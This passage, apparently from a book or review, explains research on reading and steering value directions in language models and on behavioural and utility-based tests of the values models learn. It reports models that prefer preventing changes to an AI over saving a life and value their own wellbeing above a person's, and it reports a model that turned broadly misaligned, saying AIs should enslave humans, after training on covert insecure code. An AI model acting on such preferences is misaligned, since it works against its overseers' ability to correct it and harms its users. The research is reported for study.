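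In this model, even heavy-tailed errors only reduce the expected result to that of a random plan. Strong search would seriously harm her only if large errors tended to coincide with bad outcomes, which would break the assumption that V and ε are independent. The plan that deceives her doctors is an example, because the deception would also stop them from treating her. The model can also be too pessimistic. If a few plans are so good that V has a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores will mostly come from good plans rather than large errors.

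Engineers could not easily measure the tail of the error distribution, because the plans that matter most are unlike any that people have judged, but they could limit how hard the assistant searches for high-scoring plans. With heavy-tailed errors, a plan's expected true value rises with its score at first and falls only once scores become extreme. An assistant that settled for a fairly good score could therefore serve the smoker better than one that looked for the highest.

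## Experiments that read and steer value representations in language models

Engineers have to find a model's concept of health among its activations before they can make the model pursue it. Researchers have mostly searched in models whose parameters are public, many of them with fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may organise values differently.

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset, which tests how well language models predict people's judgements about everyday moral situations. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT, an early language model, contains a direction that roughly separates actions people approve of from actions they condemn. Later studies look for a separate direction for each value, often using the values in Schwartz's theory.

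### From paired texts to a direction

The search starts with texts that express a value and texts that do not. Researchers run both through the model, record the activations at one layer (one stage of the calculation) and train a probe to tell them apart. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, used the classifier

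P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into values near 1, and large negative numbers into values near 0. Training adjusts w and b until P(e) is high for texts that express the value and low for the others. The value direction is w divided by its Euclidean length.

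Suppose the activations are (2, 1, −1), w is (1.2, 1.6, 0) and b is −5. Then w · e + b is 2.4 + 1.6 − 5 = −1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.27. Dividing w by its length, 2, gives the value direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

What a probe learns depends on its training texts. Jin and colleagues first asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write some texts that expressed the value of security and others that did not. The texts about security often contained words like "digital", "online" and "financial", and the two sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. A probe could therefore separate them by detecting the topics of computers and banking, without representing security as a value.

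The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the scene and sentence structure changed as little as possible. This raised the number of shared frequent words from 3 to 17. Three people checked 200 of the texts, and each judged at least 95% of them suitable. About 100 pairs per value were enough to find a direction.

Researchers can inspect a direction by putting it through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next words. In a Llama model, the direction for achievement favoured "perseverance" and "persistence", and the one for hedonism favoured "indulge" and "treats". But the direction for security favoured "Installing", and the one for power favoured "politician". The matched texts evidently reduced the influence of topic, but may not have removed it.

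### What steering adds to reading

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers use steering to test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. They add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its answers change as predicted. If they do, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, then activity along the direction can influence what the model does.

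Jin and colleagues used the smallest push that makes the probe report the value with a chosen probability P₀:

ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · e − b) / ‖w‖

Here ε is the size of the push and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If P₀ is 0.9 in the example above, ε is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. Adding 1.6 times the direction changes the activations to (2.96, 2.28, −1), which raises the probe's output from 0.27 to 0.9.

Researchers steered Llama-2-7b-chat towards each of Schwartz's ten values and asked it 100 open-ended questions about each one. Three people rated a selection of the answers and judged that 79 to 87% of the steered ones prioritised the intended value. When the researchers instead prompted the model to play someone with that value, only 30 to 43% of its answers prioritised it. Steering also worked when they prompted the model to play someone who violated the value.

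Steering impaired the model's other abilities. Its score on four subjects from a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues added a classifier that turned steering off for questions unrelated to the value, which raised the score to 45.5%.

These results show that the directions affect what the model says, but not whether they represent what people value. One test question was whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal celebrations. The unsteered model began to list pros and cons, while the steered model called traditional holidays a source of joy and connection. Steering made the model argue for tradition, which is different from giving it a better estimate of how much the questioner cares about tradition.

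### Values expressed by default and on request

A model can express a value because of tendencies it acquired in training, or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had the models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then calculated each direction without training a classifier:

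v = average activations when the value is expressed − average activations when it is not

This gave an intrinsic direction (without the instruction) and a prompted direction (with it) for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers added each direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered Schwartz's portraits questionnaire on a six-point scale. They also removed from each direction the part that pointed the same way as its counterpart, to test the remainder's effect.

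| Direction added | Average rise in English | Average rise over five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 |
| Intrinsic, with the overlap removed | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Prompted, with the overlap removed | 1.31 | 1.62 |

The intrinsic direction lost most of its effect without the overlap, but the prompted direction kept more than half. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value to find out what else the prompted direction contained. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In this model's 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

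Adding the average of these differences also made the model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more reliably. These instructions are unrelated to Schwartz's values, so part of each prompted direction seems to represent instruction-following. Researchers who find value directions by telling a model to play a certain kind of person may therefore be partly measuring how well it follows instructions.

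The directions also affected behaviour outside the questionnaire. In a benchmark that records how models act in text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. But "intrinsic" means only that no prompt asked for the value. A chatbot's default manner is a role it learned in training, so an intrinsic direction could belong to that role.

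### From abstract descriptions to concrete decisions

A useful concept of a value should apply to more than definitions. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions found in abstract writing also appear in stories and decisions. The study covered six models with between three and nine billion parameters, and ten values, including patriotism, curiosity and rest. Most of these values differ from Schwartz's.

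For each value, researchers generated 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated sentences, then had a language model write a short explanation of each sentence. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how closely it related to the value. The researchers trained probes to predict these scores and applied them to other texts. One was a story in which children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, with no mention of curiosity.

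In all six models, the probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values, whether the texts were abstract explanations, stories or the reasoning behind decisions. The probes therefore respond to more than the name of a value.

Steering had less uniform effects. Steering along a value's direction changed how likely the model was to judge a story relevant to the value, and which of two actions it chose in a dilemma. But the average judgement about the abstract explanations stayed close to 50%, however strongly the researchers steered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as anchors that steering cannot easily move.

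The choice of texts could also explain this difference. The model was almost certain whether each explanation was relevant to the value, whereas the sets of stories and dilemmas excluded those on which its answer was already one-sided. Suppose steering always adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. Steering would then raise a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 99% only to about 99.6%.

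| Text | Probability of "relevant" before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| A story that could go either way | 50% | 73% |
| An explanation clearly about the value | 99% | 99.6% |
| An explanation clearly about something else | 1% | 2.7% |

The average for the two explanations rises only from 50% to about 51%, although the steering is as strong as it was for the story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided judgements are hard to steer. A fairer comparison would use abstract texts that left the model as unsure as the story did.

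The probes may also have learned topics instead of values. GPT-4o scored how closely words related to patriotism, and a passage about desertion relates to patriotism as closely as one about enlisting. The unrelated sentences were about things like wildflowers in a park, so the probe never had to distinguish a patriotic act from an unpatriotic one. Steering does not settle this either, because activating the topic of patriotism might be enough to make a model choose the option more related to it.

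### Whether the directions form Schwartz's circle

If the directions represent values, they should be arranged like Schwartz's circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a refined list of 20 values and about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it.

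Twenty evenly spaced values are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

T = cos(k · 18°)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, much as Schwartz subtracts a person's average answer from her scores. They calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs and measured how well the ranking of these cosines matched the prediction.

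They compared seven steering methods. Four derive the direction from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three adjust a vector according to whether it makes the model give the desired answers. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Method | Source of the direction | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
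|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Desired answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Desired answers | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| No steering (raw activations) | | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The four methods based on activations passed the test, although ODESteer did only slightly better than the raw activations before tuning. The other three did not correlate reliably with the circle, yet they steered the model towards the intended value about as well as the first four. A vector can therefore produce the right answers for one value without capturing how that value relates to others.

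Steering towards one value with the methods that passed also tended to make the model choose answers expressing compatible values more often and opposing values less often. Steering with the methods that failed produced almost none of this pattern.

The best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The reported p-values are also too low, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent although they share only 20 directions. The difference between the two groups of methods is better supported, since it remained when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, and when they favoured examples labelled with a single value. The second check matters because texts labelled with both achievement and power could be enough to make those two directions similar.

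Other studies found a similar but imperfect structure. For each value, Han and colleagues isolated what the intrinsic and prompted directions had in common. These shared parts matched Schwartz's four broader groups fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). Jin and colleagues found that related values had similar directions, but so did security and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposed.

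A model could learn such a circle from how people write about values, or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Either would teach it something about how human values relate to one another, whatever the model itself pursues. This knowledge seems to improve with size, since larger models from the same family matched the circle better. But across families, general ability does not reliably predict how well a model matches the circle. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models tested, had a correlation of 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

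### Separating one value from the others

Abootorabi and colleagues removed the average direction before comparing values. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) show in *VIAS* how large such a shared component can be. They studied 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in three small models. Most of their scenarios involve several values, so they first compared responses that followed all the relevant values with responses that violated all of them.

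The resulting directions were nearly identical, with average cosines between 0.91 and 0.94. The researchers also calculated how many different directions the 21 vectors effectively covered, which for n vectors is

r = n² / Σ cos²(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The sum covers every ordered pair, including each vector with itself. If all 21 vectors coincide, r is 1, and if they are all at right angles to one another, r is 21. For the three models, r was between 1.1 and 1.2, so a supposed direction for innovation was mostly a direction for complying with company values in general.

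To isolate a value, Mittal and colleagues generated two responses to the same scenario, the first from a prompt that listed all the relevant values and the second from a prompt that omitted the target value. They kept a pair only if another language model judged that the first response followed the target value, the second did not, and both followed at least half of the other values. For Qwen2.5-7B, 384 of roughly 2,965 pairs remained.

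| Model | Average size of cosine before isolation | After isolation | Effective directions after isolation | Target effect ÷ side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 16.5 | −0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 16.1 | −0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.45 |

The last column shows the average change in compliance with the target value, divided by the average size of the changes in the other values. Independent control would require a ratio well above 1. In two of the models the ratio was negative, so steering towards a value made the model follow it less often on average. Although the directions had become different from one another, they did not give separate control over the values.

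Noise may account for some of the apparent separation. For Qwen, the 384 pairs come to only about 18 per value, and directions estimated from so few examples are noisy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that noise pushes cosines towards zero even if the underlying concepts overlap.

The isolated directions did help a little when the prompt also listed the relevant values. The share of scenarios in which the model followed every relevant value rose from 67.4% with the prompt alone to 69.6% in Qwen, and from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral. Both differences could be due to chance. In Phi the share rose from 60.5% to 72.6%, though the prompt alone had slightly worsened its performance.

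If value representations are entangled, engineers who steer the smoker's assistant to give more weight to her health might unintentionally make it more deferential, or reduce the weight it gives to her freedom to choose.

### The same value in different languages

A direction that depended on English words would represent a value poorly. Han and colleagues found that directions from English conversations also worked on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, started from Chinese instead, using twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness.

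The researchers took topics from news reports in *People's Daily* and generated dilemmas in Chinese, then translated them into five other languages. After people checked the texts, 14,400 dilemmas remained in each language. Each offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it, usually for short-term or personal gain. The direction for a value is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of action, scaled to length 1. They steered only the layers where this difference was largest.

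Before steering, a model's agreement with the actions could depend heavily on the language. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Steering raised its Chinese score by 19.8 points, to 83.4, but its Russian score by less than 2 points. Across four models and four languages, the average gain was 5.9 points. Directions found in Chinese also raised scores in all five other languages, so they probably represent something more general than Chinese vocabulary.

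The options being contrasted limit what the directions can represent. If the rejected option usually favours personal gain, the twelve directions may share a component for unselfish behaviour, just as the workplace directions shared one for compliance. Testing whether the directions transfer between languages would not reveal this shared component, because selfishness can be described in any language.

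### A topic, a persona or a judgement

A direction that tracks health in a model's activations could represent at least three things. It could represent a topic and be active whenever a text concerns health. It could be part of a persona and be active when the model writes as a health-conscious adviser. Or it could represent a judgement of what people value, which an assistant needs in order to serve the smoker, and be active when the person under discussion really cares about health.

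Suppose she says, after long reflection, that she would rather enjoy her evenings than live to ninety. A topic direction for health would give a high reading because her remark is about health. The reading on a persona direction would depend on the character the model was playing. A direction that tracked what she values would give a lower reading for her than for someone who had quit and was glad they had.

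Some probes are designed mainly to detect topics. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, trained on moral sentences and matched neutral ones. A probe can succeed by detecting that a text involves loyalty, whether someone in it stands by a friend or betrays one.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) separates the topic of morality from approval in 14 models, using moral, normative and descriptive pairs of sentences. Adding a "category" direction made the models 6 to 39 percentage points more likely to describe something as a moral matter. Adding a "stance" direction made their evaluations more favourable, typically by 70 to 150% of the difference between the two sentences in a pair. It did so for all three kinds of pair, so a direction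 that makes a model's moral verdicts more favourable may represent approval in general.

Another useful check is to test a probe on topics left out of its training data. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe to predict utilities that summarise which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. They removed the direction it had found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The later probes predicted preferences almost as well as the first on familiar topics. But when they left one of 13 topics out of training and tested the probes on it, only the first direction still worked. The later probes had learned facts about particular topics, which an accuracy test on familiar topics would not have shown.

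The first direction seems to track the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. When prompts gave the model different personas, the direction's scores still correlated with each persona's own preferences, with a median of 0.58. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports a related effect in eight models that played liberal and conservative characters. Probes for truth and morality gave contested statements different probabilities depending on the character, and all but one of the significant differences went the expected way. Even a probe for truth may therefore partly detect what the current character would call true.

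Comparing a persona direction with moral directions one at a time can hide its overlap with moral content as a whole. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a direction for the assistant's voice in OLMo-3 models. This direction is almost at right angles to the directions for individual moral concerns, with average cosines of about 0.08, but its overlap with a three-dimensional space of moral content is 0.51, where 1 would mean that it lies entirely inside that space. Both results are possible if some moral directions nearly coincide. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are almost the same. The direction (0, 1) is nearly at right angles to both, but it lies in the plane they define.

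| Control | What it helps to rule out | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The same scene or question with the value changed | An incidental topic | Jin and colleagues; Abootorabi and colleagues; Mittal and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Topics left out of training | A direction that works only on familiar topics | *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* |
| Separate directions for moral category and approval | A topic mistaken for a verdict | *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* |
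| Directions found with and without an instruction | Obedience to a prompt | Han and colleagues |
| The same probe under different personas | A fixed judgement mistaken for a character's view, or the reverse | *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*; *Persona Perspectives* |

These controls can rule out that a direction represents a topic or a persona, but they do not show that it represents what people value. In their steering experiments, Jin, Han, Mittal, Xu and their colleagues all scored the model's own answers, choices or self-descriptions. A model could accurately represent what the smoker cares about while its own answers express quite different values.

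A direct test would use people whose values had been measured separately and differed from one another's and from the model's usual answers. The direction would have to vary with each person's values while the topic and the model's persona stayed the same. Steering should then change the model's predictions about a person without changing the opinions it expresses as its own. For example, if researchers raised the model's estimate of how much the smoker values her health, it should give a higher probability that she would accept a nicotine patch, but give her neighbour the same advice as before.

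## Behavioural tests of the values language models learn

Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a person's values by studying its behaviour, without looking inside it. They show the model some of the person's choices and ask it to predict others. An AI assistant in use would face the same task. It would see a small sample of what the person does and says, but its actions could affect many things she has never had to choose between.

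In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx describes the value generalization problem, which is how to infer what people value in situations their past behaviour doesn't cover. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there, so nothing in his past behaviour shows it. Statistics can fill some of these gaps. Spotify can predict that someone will like a band she has never heard because many people with similar tastes have already listened to it. There is no such record for new technologies or unprecedented disasters. The problem also grows as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more kinds of outcome.

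### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is solvable because people value many things for the sake of other things. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health. He proposes that the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much she expects it to improve her prospects regarding another outcome, xᵢ. Suppose the smoker values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes a new vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu would fall from 3 to 1, so the impact is 2. If she dislikes injections enough to value the injection itself at −1, the vaccine is worth 1 to her overall. An AI that knew these numbers could predict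 that she would accept it. If she believed the vaccine did nothing, it would be worth −1 to her and she would refuse it, even though she dislikes flu just as much.

The argument assumes that calculations of expected value connect people's values. De Font-Reaulx claims that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this, but the brain recordings described earlier support it only moderately, and only for choices between familiar goods. The desert island experiment fits the assumption better, since items there took their value from a goal. But if Millidge is right that people also acquire values through repeated association, no chain of means and ends would predict those values.

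Even if the premise is true, the method can only derive values from more basic ones. It explains why almost anyone can predict a stranger's view of scorpions or a global catastrophe, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive and well. It is less useful for deciding how much the smoker's evenings should count against her health, which may not follow from anything more basic. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because she wrongly believes it barely affects her health.

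### Whether models extend the value or the style

An AI that observes someone's choices has to work out which features of the chosen options mattered to that person. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. A good assistant would recommend other doctors who take time to explain treatments, while a poor one would recommend more family doctors.

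The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In the examples, a deep value always goes together with a shallow preference, and in the test they come apart. One item concerns a user choosing AI agents for legal work:

| Stage | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm and sends frequent updates (the user always chooses this one) | Corrects past errors and sends updates only when necessary |
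| Test | Avoids harm and sends updates only when necessary | Corrects past errors and sends frequent updates |

In the test, the first agent makes sure messages do not unintentionally harm the legal team or its cases, and interrupts only when it has to. The second agent looks for errors in the messages, fixes them, and reports often and in detail. A model that predicts the user will choose the first agent has extended the value, and one that predicts the second has extended the preference about updates.

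The study used eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and five come from Schwartz's list. The study combined these with 20 shallow preferences, such as formal or informal address, in eight areas including healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 20 or 40 examples, followed by one test question.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers. On average, they chose the option with the deep value 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all were significantly below chance. The number of examples made almost no difference. Larger models did not reliably do better, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model chose the deep value more often. Rates varied more between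 values, and only tradition, at 51%, reached chance.

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials in three studies with people. In the first, participants rated whether each item was a deep value or a shallow preference. For the preferences kept in the benchmark, about 90% of the ratings that chose one or the other matched the researchers' classification. In the second, 20 people were told which value a user preferred and predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, 21 people matched options to the values and preferences they expressed, with 98% accuracy. Models scored 95% and 99% on the last two tasks. They can evidently recognise these values when someone names them, but they rarely infer them from a user's choices.

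However, none of these studies had people take the test itself, so nobody knows whether people would do better than the models. The examples fit both explanations perfectly, just as many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a user might really care most about updates. A low rate therefore shows which explanation models favour when the evidence supports both equally, not that they misread it.

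One follow-up partly answers this objection. When the researchers told the models to follow the user's underlying values over conflicting shallow preferences, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking the models to write a short rationale first lowered it to 25%, apparently because the models often mentioned the surface features in their rationales. But even with the instruction, the models still had to decide which feature was the value. In the legal item, a reader could reasonably think the user values being kept informed. One of the examples even includes the explanation that regular updates may help prevent problems, which makes them a means of avoiding harm.

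The nine models are also several generations old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The test would be more informative if it compared newer models with people, using examples in which the value and the preference usually coincided but sometimes did not.

### Learning from a human sense of similarity

How a learner generalises from a few examples depends on which cases it treats as similar. Suppose it has learned that people rate stealing sweets at 10 out of 100 and sharing sweets with a colleague at 80, and it has to judge stealing a colleague's pen. If it gives the theft example a weight of 0.9 and the sharing example 0.1, it predicts a rating of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. If the shared word "colleague" leads it to use weights of 0.3 and 0.7 instead, it predicts 59 and may take the pen.

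In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether models learn human values better when they judge similarity more as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions on morality and nine other scales, including honesty, fairness and loyalty, and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from about 20 language models, and measured each model's representational alignment as the correlation between its judgements and people's.

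The researchers then gave each model's similarity judgements to a simple learning program, which could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating as its reward. It was trained on 25 of the 50 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

Models with more human-like similarity judgements chose better among the new actions on nine of the ten scales, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.63. The exception was difficulty, which probably depends more on who is doing the action. The similarity judgements themselves seem to matter, not just a model's general ability, because every model performed better when the researchers gradually replaced its judgements with people's.

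A control experiment replaced human similarity with similarity in description length. The table shows results from the practice phase, where a bad choice is one that scores below 50.

| What the program had to learn | Average score, human similarity | Bad choices | Average score, length similarity | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 44.1 | 594 |
| Fairness | 94.4 | 15 | 45.7 | 530 |
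| Length of the description | 70.2 | 72 | 80.4 | 31 |

Human similarity helps with human values because it suits that task, and it is worse than length for learning about length.

Wynn and colleagues also conclude that human-like representations make learning safer, but their evidence is mixed. During practice, more aligned programs tended to make slightly more bad choices for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty (correlations of 0.10 to 0.22). The programs could also try each action many times, so the experiment tests learning from few actions more than learning from little feedback.

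Nine chatbots did the morality task directly, and most averaged less than one immoral choice. The correlation between their representational alignment and their scores was only 0.1, probably because nearly all of them did well. They may have learned the usual moral judgements before the task began. Learning the values of someone who disagrees with the average would be harder, but the experiment did not test this because every rating was an average over 20 people in the United States.

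### Putting numbers on one person's preferences

Some AI agents ask a language model how much a person would pay for various things, fit a utility function to the answers and act on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one function can fit such answers. For one to fit, a model that estimates a smoker would pay €8 for a box of gum and €12 for a box of patches should estimate that she would pay €4 to exchange the gum for the patches. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers.

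The smoker's own answers might not fit a utility function either, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals suggest. An agent that fitted one to them anyway could serve her badly even if each estimate were reasonable, because its choice would depend on which questions it happened to ask.

### Utility functions for a model's own choices

Researchers can also ask a model about its own preferences. The answers are evidence of its dispositions, which may differ from its concept of what people value.

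Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of its utility. Φ turns the result into a probability, as in the formula for monkeys choosing between juices. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 79% of the time.

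The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed one. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

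Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They got these rates by fitting a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives, which makes the rates very sensitive to differences in b. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives a rate of ten to one, but a gap of 1.15 gives only about three to one.

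The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, which cancels out any preference for the first option. But pooling also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the outcomes. The good fit supports the view that models choose as if they were maximising a utility function, much as satisfying GARP does for people, but it provides little evidence about how a model reaches its choices.

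### How far the choices depend on the question

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer a better version of it at least as often. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and counted the cases in which a model's preference never fell as the outcome improved.

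| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved consistency more than size did, and the middle model was the most consistent. The test is strict because each series has six steps and a small dip at any of them counts as failure. If dips were independent, a chance of about 5% at each step would produce Mini's 74.3%, and a chance of about 20% would produce Nano's 25.3%. The better models may therefore be fairly coherent with occasional slips.

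Tests of how small changes in wording affect models' answers have given mixed results. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models' moral preferences can look consistent when a question is phrased one way but inconsistent when it is phrased several ways. *Framing Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which equivalent wordings drew different answers. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika's team had found that their models' utilities remained stable under rephrasing and translation into seven languages.

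Trhlik and colleagues suspected that models' choices depend more on the task surrounding a question than on its wording. They had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In a related experiment on countries, changing the task significantly altered one model's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30.

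The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Finer comparisons were much less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme of the five tasks, and by a factor of 1.55 between tasks on average. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

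These results are consistent with the rough ranking but undermine precise claims about how many lives a model would trade. They also make it uncertain whose preferences the tests measure. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. Mazeika's team used the same kind of question to have a Llama model simulate the preferences of American politicians. One model can evidently produce many sets of preferences, and the set it produces by default is not its estimate of anyone else's. Even the default set may predict the model's behaviour poorly, since *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by their choices.

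### When one bad habit spreads

Further training can change a model's dispositions far beyond the behaviour it targets. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful advice, said that AIs should enslave humans or misbehaved in other ways about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

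Training on the same code did not produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The change therefore seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the assistant, rather than on the code alone. The easiest way for training to make a model sabotage its users' code may be to strengthen a general tendency to act like someone who would do that.

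*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this. It describes a pattern of activations associated with morally questionable characters, which became more active after such training. Steering the model towards or away from this pattern could increase or reduce the misbehaviour, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change. The entangled value directions in the previous section also suggest that models group different kinds of good conduct together. Because of this grouping, training a model to be honest in one area might improve its conduct in others, but a narrow mistake in training can also do broad damage.

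Training that changes a model's conduct may leave its concept of human values unchanged. After such training, the model might recommend a stronger brand of cigarette to a smoker and still predict correctly that she would regret smoking it. Researchers could check this by having the model predict real people's choices before and after the training, then comparing any loss of accuracy with the change in its advice.
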